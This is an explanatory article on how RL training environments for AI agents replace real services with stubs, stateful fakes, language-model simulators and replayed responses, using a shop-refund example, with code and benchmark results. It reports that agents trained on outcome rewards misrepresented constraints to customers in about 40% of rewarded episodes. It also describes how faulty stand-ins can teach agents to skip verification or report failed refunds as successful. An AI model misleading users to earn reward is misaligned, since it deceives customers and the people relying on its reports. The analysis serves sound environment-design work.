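# Mocked services and replayed responses in reinforcement learning environments for AI agents

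## Why training environments replace real services

Mocked services and replayed responses replace outside computer systems in the training of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to do things such as look up an order, search the web, book a meeting or pay someone. In ordinary use, the tools connect to external services, which are systems the agent's trainer does not fully control, such as a payment company's interface or a public website. During training, the agent attempts the same kinds of task an enormous number of times and makes many mistakes, and few external services can handle that. Builders therefore connect the tools to a stand-in, which may be a program that imitates the service, a store of previously recorded responses, or a second language model that writes plausible answers.

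### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it picks each action based on what it has observed so far. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely. A batch and its adjustment make up one training step.

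The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the standard mathematics of decisions under partial information. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It also has observations, which are what the agent sees, and a reward function, which supplies the score. The agent never sees the state itself, so it has to choose each action from the history of its observations and actions.

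A refund assistant for an online shop might have three tools: `get_order` reads the shop's order database, `issue_refund` returns money through a payment service, and `send_email` emails the customer. The state consists of every order, payment and message in those systems. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai et al., 2025) treats any tool call as either a read or a write on an underlying database. The refund assistant fits this description well, since `get_order` only reads the state and the other two tools change it.

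Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 1182 arrived broken. The policy calls `get_order`, which returns a lamp at $40, a rug at $25, a card payment of $65 and no earlier refund. It then calls `issue_refund` for $40, which returns a confirmation and adds a partial refund to the payment in the environment's state. Finally, it calls `send_email` to tell the customer, and stops. A grader, the program that computes the reward, compares the final state with the expected one. The reward is 1 if there is one $40 refund and one email to the right address, and nothing else has changed. If the policy refunds the full $65, the reward is 0.

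*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support training environment from Uber AI Solutions. Its order lookup and refund tools run on mock databases, and its reward compares the final state with a prepared answer. That comparison doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer. With outcome rewards alone, the agent had misrepresented some constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward, so the builders added checks that compare the agent's statements with the tool responses.

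Many current systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close relative of it. The policy makes several attempts at one task, and the algorithm gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. When every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *ASTRA* (2026) points out, the group provides no learning signal.

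The comparison makes sense only if the attempts face the same problem. *TAPO* (2026) describes these methods as sampling attempts at the same task "with identical initial states". The algorithm attributes differences in reward between attempts to the policy's actions, even when a different starting state caused them. If an earlier attempt already refunded the lamp in order 1182, the payment service refuses a sensible request, the reward is 0, and training discourages the right behavior. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates the size of such an error when eight attempts are all correct but the grader wrongly fails one. That attempt receives an advantage of −2.47, and each of the others receives +0.35. A payment outage that spoiled one of eight otherwise correct attempts would have the same effect.

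### The load on a live service

Group methods multiply the number of calls. Suppose a training step covers 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout makes 20 tool calls. A complaint about a broken lamp would probably need fewer calls, but 20 is reasonable for a complaint that spans several orders. The step then contains 1,024 rollouts and 20,480 calls, and a run of 350 steps contains about 7.2 million calls. These figures are illustrative, but published set-ups are of a similar order. *ToolAnchor* (2026) uses 32 prompts with 16 attempts each and allows up to 100 turns per attempt, or at most 51,200 turns per batch. Sakib's experiment, with a small 2-billion-parameter model, used 24 prompts with 8 attempts each and allowed up to 21 calls per attempt, or about 4,000 calls per step.

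Service companies cap traffic well below what this requires. The payment company Stripe's documentation page *Rate limits* lists caps of 100 requests per second for a live account, 25 per second for most single operations, and 50 requests in progress at once. In Stripe's sandbox, a test area where no money moves, the overall limit is 25 per second. If all 20,480 calls went there, one training step would take almost 14 minutes, and 350 steps would take more than three days. A refund assistant would send only some of its calls to the payment service, so the wait would be shorter. The cap on simultaneous requests is harder to avoid, since 1,024 parallel rollouts can easily have more than 50 requests open at once. Stripe raises limits for high-traffic customers, but a large increase requires at least six weeks' notice. Email limits can be even lower. Intuit's *Sandbox FAQ*, for developers who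 build on the company's accounting software, lists a limit of 40 test emails a day, so a training step with one email per rollout would use nearly 26 days' allowance.

People who train search agents have complained mainly about price and delay. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run with live web search on a model of 8 billion parameters. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, partly because tool calls were slow. The bursts of simultaneous calls also risked rate limits and failures at the search provider. The paper estimates that two other projects spent more than $2,900 and more than $4,300 on search. The $350 was measured, while the larger figures are estimates in a paper that argues for training without live calls. Practicing on a real payment service can also lose money. Stripe keeps the processing fee on the original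 charge when a merchant refunds it, according to its page *Understanding fees for refunded payments*, so the merchant would lose that fee on every practice refund of a real payment.

Some services also try to keep automated visitors out. Stripe's *Automated testing* recommends using mock data because security measures in the company's payment forms prevent automated testing. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, mentions that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site.

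Live data also keeps changing. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists shuffled search results, session-dependent prices and variable response times as features of interfaces made for human visitors. In the refund example, an order might change from "shipped" to "delivered" between the third and fourth attempts, which might change the correct decision.

The most serious objection to training on real services is that some actions can't be undone. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, merchants have only "a very short window" to cancel a refund, after which they have to charge the customer again. A sent email has no such window. If a half-trained policy got one rollout in ten wrong, each step would send about a hundred mistaken refunds or messages to real people. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, therefore says that an agent whose actions have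 real side effects must train against a sandboxed copy, mock back ends or a dry-run mode, never the live system. Higher rate limits and a larger budget wouldn't reduce this risk. Incidents on real websites, discussed later under side effects, suggest that the risk is real.

### Control and realism

Many of the problems with live services come from a lack of control. Control has four parts, and an environment can have any three without the fourth, as four versions of the refund environment show.

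| Property | Meaning | A refund environment that lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The builder can return the environment to the same starting state before another rollout. | Each parallel worker has a private, predictable payment account and can add any order to it, but past refunds stay on the account. The next rollout finds the lamp already refunded. |
| Repeatability | The same actions from the same starting state bring the same responses. | Each rollout starts from a fresh private copy with any orders the builder likes, but the payment program times out at random. The same refund succeeds once and fails the next time. |
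| Isolation | Parallel rollouts cannot affect one another. | One predictable program, which the builder can fill and restore between batches, serves all 16 attempts at once. The first refund of the lamp blocks the other fifteen. |
| Freedom to set up rare situations | The builder can create starting states that production seldom shows. | Each rollout gets an identical private copy of last Tuesday's database. It contains no disputed payment, and the builder has no way to add one. |

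The sandboxes that service companies offer meet some training needs but not others. The test cards in Stripe's *Testing* produce declined payments, fraud warnings and disputes on demand, so a builder can create rare situations when needed. But according to the same page, one test on a card can affect later tests with that card. Stripe allows up to five sandboxes, according to *Test your integration*, which is too few to give each of 1,024 parallel rollouts its own. At Intuit, a developer cannot reset the sample data in a sandbox company and can only delete everything and start over. These products are adequate for programmers who check an integration a few times a day.

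*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses mock web applications instead of real websites, because logins, rate limits and unrepeatable state prevent a builder from loading, inspecting or resetting real sites with code. The mock applications are designed with a single interface for all three operations. A trainer can load a mock mail program with an empty inbox or a large backlog, for example. Changes made in one session don't affect others, so many rollouts can share the same running application.

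Realism, as distinct from control, means that the same action in the same situation produces the same observation and effect as in production, the setting where the agent will eventually work. The live payment service is perfectly realistic but offers almost no control. A program that answers "refund succeeded" to every request is easy to control but wrong whenever the real service would refuse. Stripe's sandbox falls between the two. Stripe calls it "not a perfect stand-in for live API calls" because a live charge goes out to a payment gateway, while the sandbox mocks that step, so response times differ considerably.

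A training environment can be repeatable and still imitate the random failures of production services. Sakib's simulated back office, which has its own order-lookup and refund tools, uses a schedule that fixes in advance which calls will fail, based on the tool, the record involved and how often the agent has already made that call. All the attempts in a group share one schedule, and the next group gets a new one. The overall frequency of faults stays the same, and when two attempts in a group make the same call, the schedule makes it fail for both or for neither.

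If σ²(env) is the part of the reward variance that the fault schedule explains and σ²(pol) is the rest, the difference between two attempts' rewards has variance 2σ²(env) + 2σ²(pol) under separate schedules. Sharing a schedule reduces this to exactly 2σ²(pol). At the start of training, with a fault rate of 25% per eligible call, the schedule explained 33 to 38% of the reward variance.

It is less clear whether the policy learns better as a result. Final success under faults averaged 66.8% with shared schedules and 61.8% with separate ones, over three pairs of runs. But on the learning-curve measure that Sakib had registered beforehand, separate schedules did slightly better in one pair, and the result missed its criterion. Sharing also produced more groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. This happened in more than half of the groups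 with a shared schedule and about 13% of the groups without one. I don't think this is a reason to remove faults from training, since a policy trained without any reached only 56.4% on the same test.

### What builders make now

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and the growth is now in office work, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer record or building a pivot table. Many of these environments are clones of familiar products. Barber and Denain's examples include clones of Excel, the Bloomberg financial terminal and Airbnb. The Airbnb clone has realistic listings and filters, and the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack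 at about $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

The $350 search bill is small compared with those prices, and saved fees alone would rarely pay for a replica. Control and reuse are stronger reasons to build one, since one clone can support hundreds of tasks. Replicas are also getting cheaper to build. Wang and colleagues had coding agents write 94 mock web applications and test them in a browser, then trained models on tasks from those applications and 16 desktop programs. The smaller of their two models rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, a browser benchmark they had kept out of training.

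A cheaply built clone may not behave like any real product. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to use clones, but that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means letting an AI write software with little checking.

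## Stubs, working imitations and language models that play the service

A buggy website, a careful copy of Slack and a one-line function that returns the same text to every caller are all stand-ins. They fail in different ways, so a builder needs to know how a stand-in produces its answers before judging what an agent can learn from it. Software testers had terms for these long before anyone trained agents on tools. They call anything that answers in place of a real component a *test double* and distinguish several types, but papers on agent training tend to call them all mocks.

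### Kinds of stand-in

A *stub* returns fixed answers that its author wrote in advance, and it keeps no state. It usually has nothing to return for a request the author didn't anticipate. A stub for `get_order` can be a single line that returns an order with a lamp, a rug and a $65 payment for any order number.

A *mock*, in the strict sense used by software testers, also checks the calls it receives. The programmer lists the expected calls before the test starts, such as one `issue_refund` for $40 on order 1182, and the test fails if the actual calls differ. In agent training, the grader does this checking. A grader that compares the agent's calls with a reference list works like a mock, so it can fail an agent that completes the task correctly with calls that aren't on the list. The refund grader described earlier avoids this problem because it checks only the final state.

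A *fake* is a working program that is simpler than the original, such as a database held in memory instead of on a server. Most fakes that matter for agents are *stateful*, meaning they store the changes the agent makes. A payment company's own sandbox is also a stateful fake, though its builders have the advantage of owning the original.

*Service virtualization* comes from the testing departments of large companies. Its tools imitate a service over the network, so the program that calls the service needs no changes. They imitate only the behavior that the tests use. Builders create the imitation from recorded traffic, logs, an interface specification or handwritten rules, and can set its response times. Depending on how it is built, the imitation may behave like a stub, a replay of old responses or a stateful fake.

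Agent training has added the *model-simulated service*, in which a language model writes the responses that a service would give.

The table compares these stand-ins on three properties and one test. In the test, the agent looks up order 1182, refunds $40 for the broken lamp, then calls `get_order` again to confirm. The real shop would show the refund.

| Stand-in | Keeps state? | Validates input? | Answers requests its author did not foresee? | Second `get_order` after the refund |
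|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | No | No, beyond matching a request to its list | No, or with the same answer as always | The original order, with no refund |
| Strict mock | Only a log of calls | Compares calls with the expected list | Treats them as failures | The original order, and a failed test if the list has only one lookup |
| Stateful fake | Yes | As far as its author wrote the rules | Correctly if its general rules cover them, otherwise with an error | The order with a $40 refund |
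| Service virtualization | If the builder configures it | If the builder configures it | Depends on how the builder made it | Either version |
| Model-simulated service | Only through the text in its prompt | Unreliably | Yes, with something plausible | Probably the refund, if the prompt includes the earlier call |

Careful agents make that second lookup, which can lower their reward when the service is a stub. The policy sees an order with no refund on it and may reasonably issue the refund again, and the stub returns "succeeded" again. Because a stub has no database to inspect, the grader has to count calls, and it finds two refunds and gives a reward of 0. Rollouts that never checked get a reward of 1, so training makes checking less likely.

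Stubs do no such harm when the agent's actions can't change the answer, as with a table of shipping rates. Tools that only read data are common. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the tools in three public datasets into those that read, write or process data. Read tools made up more than 75% of the total, and in some cases more than 90%. An environment with hundreds of tools may therefore give an agent little practice with actions that change anything.

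### Building a stateful fake

A builder starts from the *schema*, which lists each tool's name, arguments and return fields. The schema shows which records the tools need, and the builder fills a small starting database with them. Each tool then becomes a function that reads or changes the database. Finally, every rollout needs a private copy of the data and a way to restore it. A minimal fake for two of the refund tools fits in a few lines of Python:

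```python
import copy

START = {"1182": {"lamp": 40, "rug": 25, "paid": 65, "refunded": 0}}
sessions = {}

def reset(session):
    sessions[session] = copy.deepcopy(START)

def get_order(session, order_id):
    return sessions[session].get(order_id, {"error": "no such order"})

def issue_refund(session, order_id, amount):
    order = sessions[session].get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return {"error": "no such order"}
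    if amount <= 0 or order["refunded"] + amount > order["paid"]:
        return {"error": "invalid amount"}
    order["refunded"] += amount
    return {"status": "succeeded", "amount": amount}
```

The `reset` function gives each rollout, identified by its session name, its own copy of the starting data, so sixteen rollouts can refund the same lamp without affecting one another. After a $40 refund, `get_order` shows 40 under "refunded", and a second $40 refund returns an error because only $25 is left. But this check on the amount is the program's only payment rule. The program has no disputed payments, pending refunds or closed cards, so an agent never encounters them in training there.

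*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVE, a much larger collection that IBM researchers built. It has 20 stateful services with 343 tools, covering banking, calendars, shopping, travel and other fields. Each service runs as a separate server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to discover and call tools. The payments server has ten tools for invoices, refunds and automatic notifications, and the file system server has 40. Every rollout gets its own session ID, and a reset always restores the same starting state.

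Tasks also have to match the data on the server. A language model that writes tasks from the tool list alone will mention accounts and devices that don't exist there, and the resulting calls fail. The PROVE pipeline therefore calls the servers' search and list tools first and collects identifiers, names and value ranges that exist. It keeps only useful entries, such as accounts with a balance above zero, and a language model writes tasks around them. The pipeline then replays each finished conversation on a freshly reset server and discards the conversation if the error rate exceeds 30%. The final training set has 13,517 examples, of which 10,895 are conversations with these servers.

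The reward combines a fake with something close to a strict mock. It gives credit for calls that run without error and for covering a reference list of calls in a valid order. It deducts for extra calls once they exceed half the length of the reference list, rounded up. The refund task has three reference calls, so the agent can make five before the deduction starts, and the second `get_order` does not trigger it. An error in the fake's own rules directly affects training. If the payments server wrongly rejected a valid refund, the agent would lose part of the credit for a correct call.

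Abdelaziz and colleagues call their servers "live" because a program executes each call, but the banks and shops are local imitations and use no third-party production service. They contrast these servers with a *static cache*, a store of responses prepared in advance. They argue that adding a new field requires only a new server, while a cache needs a response for every call the agent might make. They also list reproducible starting conditions as an advantage, but a cache is at least as repeatable. Their strongest argument is that a server's responses can depend on earlier actions, as the second `get_order` illustrates. For example, a transfer can fail because the agent has already spent the balance.

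They trained four models for 350 steps of GRPO and tested them on three benchmarks. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests sequences of tool calls. τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. T-Eval scores skills such as planning and retrieval separately.

| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
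| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 | 25.0 → 28.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 25.8 → 29.3 | 78.8 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 21.8 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 | 24.9 → 31.3 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

The gains are uneven. Granite's BFCL score stayed flat because small losses in three categories offset a 6.5-point improvement on tasks with a missing tool. Qwen3-8B's τ²-bench score rose by 3.5 points even though its training reward barely changed during the run, so some gains of that size may be noise. BFCL and τ²-bench also run on their own programmed environments, so progress on them shows that skills transfer from one imitation to another, which is a weaker result than transfer to a production service.

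Reinforcement learning on the servers did better in 11 of 12 comparisons than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, in which a model learns to copy recorded conversations. On τ²-bench, supervised fine-tuning left three of the four models below their starting scores. But no experiment trained the same models on cached responses, so the case against caches rests on reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

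### Automating the work, and what resists it

Writing 20 servers is manageable, but writing hundreds by hand is not. Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, automated the process for toolsets that they took from existing agent data:

1. A language model cleans up the tool descriptions and standardizes the names and types of the arguments.
2. It works out what application the tools belong to and writes a database of three to five records as a Python dictionary. The records agree with one another, so an order number from a search tool also works in a cancellation tool.
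3. It writes one Python function per tool, along with unit tests. The tests check that a valid call runs, that the output has the right fields and that a write really changes the database.
4. The pipeline repairs or regenerates whatever fails, tests it again, and discards toolsets that keep failing.

About 20% of the toolsets dropped out. Most of these depended on external services, complicated real-time state, or field-specific side effects that a dictionary could not reproduce faithfully. In the refund example, order lookup would easily survive this process, but parcel tracking that relies on a carrier's live data probably would not, and neither would a refund that a bank settles two days later.

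The share of services that resist faithful imitation may well be higher than 20%. The pipeline derives the code and the tests from the same description, so the tests can reveal bugs in the program but not differences from the real service. Comparing the imitation with a real account would reveal those differences. The clean-up step also changes the interface. Its prompt limits each tool to four parameters and calls for tools that a single function can implement, so an agent may practice on a simpler tool than the one it will meet in production.

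Shi and colleagues collected more than 1,000 code repositories for real MCP servers and had a language model rewrite the source code as self-contained Python functions. The first version is meant to reproduce everything the original does. If it fails its tests, the model may simplify the internal logic but must keep the original input and output formats. This preserves the interface, which Zhou and colleagues allow to change, but the simplification can remove rules without any visible sign. For example, a converted refund tool might accept the same arguments as the original but lack its check for disputed payments.

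Automation is attractive because it can produce a wide variety of environments. ToolVerse has 422, with 4,438 tools. Qwen3-8B scored 28.9% on BFCL and 27.9% on τ²-bench before training, 35.0% and 27.3% after training on 100 of the environments, and 37.5% and 32.4% after training on all 422. The smaller set improved only the BFCL score, which suggests that the range of environments matters as well as the amount of practice. These runs also used a modified version of GRPO that scores each turn separately, so the gains over the untrained model don't come from the environments alone.

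### Rebuilding a website from what a browser shows

A website seldom comes with a schema. Visitors can see its pages and what happens after a click, but not its database or server code. The mock web applications described earlier avoid this difficulty by imitating a type of product. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead try to rebuild particular sites in *WebAnything*.

An AI agent called the Explorer–Builder first visits the real site and saves its layout, images and fonts, along with observations from before and after each action. It treats the open and closed states of a menu as separate evidence, even though the web address is the same. The agent then writes a local site that reproduces the observed behavior. Pages share their data, so an item saved on one page appears on another, and the site has fixed starting data and a reset. Because the buttons run working code, the site can support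 actions that nobody recorded, which a simple recording of the pages could not.

A separate verifier, which can't edit the code, then tests a frozen copy of the site against the evidence and a list of required pages and workflows. If the copy contradicts the evidence, the builder repairs the code. If the evidence doesn't show what should happen, the explorer returns to the real site to record more. In the rebuilt version of Figma, a design tool, the comment box appeared in the wrong place, and the original capture was clear enough for a repair without another visit. Independent checks seem worthwhile, since the builder's own checks passed in 219 of 229 recorded cases and the verifier still found discrepancies in 39 of the 229.

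The method produced 244 sites and 12,984 tasks that an agent had completed. Recorded model costs averaged $2.63 per site over 84 sites. That excludes some model calls and all browser costs, but it is still far below the $20,000 that a specialist company charges for a simple replica. Of 85 construction runs, 59 passed, 15 were blocked at the original site, 6 failed and 5 left no report.

Sites that looked like the original did not always work like it. Xie and colleagues compared five of their automatically built sites with versions from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build mirrors together. Human raters who didn't know which version was which judged the automatic one closer to the original in 12 of 14 page views and rated the other two as ties. But the automatic sites passed 19 of 30 interaction tests, while WebHarbor's passed 23. In a separate comparison with VeriEnv,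 another project that clones websites, the automatic sites passed 29 of 33 tests and VeriEnv's passed 21. The interaction tests are probably the better guide, because an agent in training acts on the site as well as looking at it.

Observing a service from outside also misses whatever nobody triggers, and better verification can't fix that. On a payment company's website, an explorer could see what a completed refund looks like only if someone had made one. It would learn that the company refuses refunds on disputed payments only if it found a disputed payment and tried to refund it. The builder has to guess the rules that nobody triggered during the capture or leave them out of the copy.

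A 9-billion-parameter model solved 22 of 91 tasks on REAL, a benchmark of website replicas, before supervised fine-tuning on 5,856 recorded attempts from these sites, and 31 afterwards. This shows that the sites can supply useful training examples, but it doesn't test reinforcement learning on them.

### Language models that play the service

A model-simulated service needs no database or tool functions. A second language model receives the agent's call and some background in a prompt, then writes the response. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, Simia.

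In its customer-service version, the prompt contains the rules of the business, a reference conversation, the history of the current rollout and the agent's latest message. The simulator's instructions are to check the format of a tool call and return an error if the call is malformed. If the reference conversation contains the information the agent requested, the simulator should reuse it; otherwise, it should generate a reasonable result. The same model plays the customer and, at the end, reads the whole conversation and sets the reward to 0 or 1.

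If the reference conversation for the refund task includes the contents of order 1182, the simulator can copy them when the agent looks up that order. If the agent also looks up the customer's previous order, which isn't in the reference, the simulator has to make up the contents. The paper gives a similar example from an airline task, in which the agent requests the profile of a customer whose details appear nowhere in the reference. The simulator invents an email address, a home address, a date of birth, a credit card and a "regular" membership, and attaches a reservation number from the existing data. These details all look plausible, but if the airline's baggage rules depend on membership, the invented "regular" status determines whether the agent should charge for a bag.

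Li and colleagues compared this kind of training with training in a programmed environment on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks across several applications. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it for 64 steps with GRPO.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
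| Then GRPO in the benchmark's own environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then GRPO with the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the simulator trained a better agent than the environment it imitated, and one example in the paper may explain why. When a calendar action failed, the benchmark's environment returned a short, fixed error message, whereas the simulator explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which made the problem easier to correct. Real office software may not return such helpful messages.

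The result is also narrower than the paper's general claim that models can simulate services without access to the underlying data, because the OfficeBench prompt included the test data for each task. On τ²-bench, the simulator had only a reference conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations raised two models' scores by about 25 points each, and reinforcement learning then added 1.7 points for one and 2.7 for the other. There was no comparison with the benchmark's own environment on those tasks.

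### When one call gets two answers

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and Simia's simulator ran at a setting that keeps much of it. Two rollouts can therefore make the same call and receive different facts. Suppose two attempts at the refund task both call `get_order` and then refund $40. The simulator returns an order that arrived last week in the first attempt, but a delivery date outside the shop's return period in the second, so the judge marks the second refund as a mistake. The rewards are 1 and 0, so training encourages the refund in one attempt and discourages it in the other.

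*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthAgent, a system designed around this problem. All rollouts of a task share a list of earlier calls, each recorded with the tool's name, arguments and response. When a new call arrives, the simulator receives the whole list in its prompt and looks for a call with the same meaning. If it finds one, it returns the stored response. Otherwise it writes a new response, which joins the list. The simulator matches and answers in one pass through the model, so consistency requires little extra computation.

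The list stays short because each task has its own small set of tools. Sixteen rollouts with ten calls each can add at most 160 entries, and the average after training was about 30. The list therefore fits in a prompt without a separate search system.

The weakness of this design is that an entry records the call but not the state in which the agent made it. The second `get_order` on order 1182 has the same tool and arguments as the first, so if the simulator follows the matching rule, it returns the old answer with no refund, as a stub would. Sharing the list between rollouts can cause another error. If one rollout refunds the lamp before any rollout has looked up the order, its first lookup may store an answer that includes the refund. Another rollout that has refunded nothing would then see a refund on its order. The paper does not report how often this happens. Its printed example suggests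 that many tasks avoid the problem. The tools in that example transcribe a voice message, find a quotation, describe a photograph and format a newsletter, and none of them changes a record that another tool reads.

SynthAgent's 15,096 tasks are also distinctive. A large model receives a short description of a person from the existing Persona Hub collection and invents a task for that person, a workflow and about four tools. It then removes important details from the instructions and gives them only to a simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. The reward depends on how many subgoals the agent reaches and how many of the necessary questions it asks, and falls to zero if the agent does something forbidden.

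The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% over the seven parts of τ²-bench and BFCL, against 36.0% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 14-billion version reached 46.3%. Much of the gain came from leaving details of the workflow out of the instructions. When Lyu and colleagues left the full workflow in, the 8-billion model scored 35.3% on τ²-bench's retail tasks instead of 57.2%, hardly above its 32.5% before training. They did not test training without the shared list, so its contribution is unknown. An agent trained with a 235-billion-parameter simulator did no better than one trained with a 30-billion-parameter simulator.

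### How often simulators get the state wrong

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues most directly that simulated tools don't need to return accurate information. The paper argues that when an agent learns to use a weather tool, it hardly matters whether the reported weather in Seattle is correct. The agent has to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and use the answer properly, so the responses only need to be reasonable and consistent. In the paper's system, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, simulates the tools and the user, and judges the results. It can also make the tasks harder as the agent improves, which is difficult in a programmed environment whose tasks are fixed in advance.

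The weather example works because the agent can't change the weather. When an agent does change something, the simulator must calculate the new state and remember it to stay consistent. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculation separately from the memory. For each of 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments, the researchers gave a language model the complete state before the call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the response text and every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

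All seven models in the main test had the right state in 99 to 100% of cases when a call changed nothing. They had the complete state right in only 10 to 23% of cases when a call did change something. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72% with one change and was at most 4% with five. A realistic refund could easily make five changes: a new refund record, a new total, a new payment status, a log entry and a timestamp.

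The models reproduced the response text much more accurately than the state. Five of them got the text exactly right in 64 to 82% of the state-changing cases, and the other two often failed only because they left out part of the required format. Liu and colleagues examined four models' errors on calls with three or more changes, and in 50 to 64% of these errors the response text was still exactly right. The agent would see "refund succeeded" with no sign that the stored order was wrong. A grader that compares final states might then give a correct rollout a reward of 0. A judge that reads only the conversation would miss the error, although a later lookup might contradict the confirmation.

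These percentages probably exaggerate the practical failure rate. The test required an exact match for the entire state, including timestamps that the model could not know without running the code. An error of one second in a log entry may not affect a refund task. The main test also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, while Simia used a reasoning model. But the test was easier in one respect, because it supplied the full state each time. Simia's simulator has to reconstruct the state from the conversation, and one mistake can affect every later answer. Specialized training helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 45.3% over all 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best general model, but its accuracy was also close to zero on cases with five or more changes.

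The strongest argument for model-simulated services is breadth. SynthAgent has thousands of small toolsets that nobody had to program, while PROVE has 20 servers. A simulator can also answer an unusual request that a small fake would reject, although this is a fault if the real service would reject it too. Some builders use simulators only when a recording is missing, which limits the amount of made-up content. Simulators also need computing power. Tang and colleagues used four of their eight graphics processors for the simulator, leaving four to train the agent.

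A simulator is safest for text that nothing later depends on, such as the wording of a product review or a news article. Balances, order histories and refunds are better kept in a program, where one line of code can reliably calculate that $25 is still refundable on order 1182.

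## Replaying recorded responses, and when they are still correct

In replay, the builder records the real service's responses once, and the environment returns a stored response whenever the agent makes the same request. This seems to avoid both the programming that a fake requires and the made-up responses that come with using a language model. Replay also seems faithful because the real service produced the responses, so nobody has to guess its rules.

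A recording of `get_order` for order 1182 contains every field exactly as the shop returned it, including odd formats that someone writing a fake would probably leave out. But the shop gave that response to one request at one moment, and the correct response to the same request may be different later.

### The condition for a correct replay

Let f(q, s) be the response to request q when the service is in state s. A recording from state s₀ contains f(q, s₀). If the real service would now be in state s, replay is correct when

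f(q, s) = f(q, s₀)

A recorded response is still correct if the parts of the service's state that affect it are the same at replay as they were at recording. For example, a recorded `get_order` response for order 1182 is still correct after a refund on order 1190, but not after a refund on order 1182. A recorded list of all unrefunded orders is wrong after either refund.

The refund task shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose the environment matches each call only on its tool name and arguments.

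| Step | Agent's call | Real service | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` for 1182 | "Paid", nothing refunded | "Paid", nothing refunded |
| 2 | `issue_refund` for $40 | "Succeeded" | "Succeeded" |
| 3 | `get_order` for 1182 | "Partially refunded", $40 | "Paid", nothing refunded |
| 4 | `issue_refund` for $40 | Error, only $25 is left | "Succeeded" |

Every entry in the last column is a genuine response from the real service, and the last two are wrong.

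What the agent learns from this depends on the grader. If the grader counts refunds, training discourages the second lookup, as it does with a stub.

A grader that reads only the conversation could instead teach the agent to ignore the second lookup, if it rewards the agent for telling the customer that the refund went through. In production, an order still marked "paid" may mean that the refund failed, and this agent would wrongly tell the customer that it had succeeded. Step 4 adds another risk, because repeated refunds never fail in this environment. If the grader doesn't count them, nothing discourages the agent from sending a payment twice.

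In *TVCACHE*, Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) give the same example with a file. A coding agent reads `foo.py`, edits it and reads it again, and a simple cache returns the old text. They warn that such errors would "silently degrade post-training", although they didn't train an agent this way to measure the damage.

A replay system usually can't inspect the state that the real service would be in, so it relies on a *cache key*, the parts of a request, and possibly of its history, that must match before the system returns a recording. A key is safe if any two calls that share it would get the same response from the real service. The agent gets wrong answers if the key omits something that affects the response, and the system misses recordings it could have used if the key includes irrelevant details.

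| Contents of the key | When it is safe | Possible error in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tool name | The task fixes the arguments, and nothing changes the answer | The agent asks for order 1128 by mistake and gets order 1182 |
| Tool name and arguments | Nothing changes the answer | The second lookup shows no refund |
| Tool name, arguments and all earlier calls | Every rollout starts in the same state, and only the agent's calls change it | The lookup misses a change by someone else, such as a delivery that the carrier has just reported |

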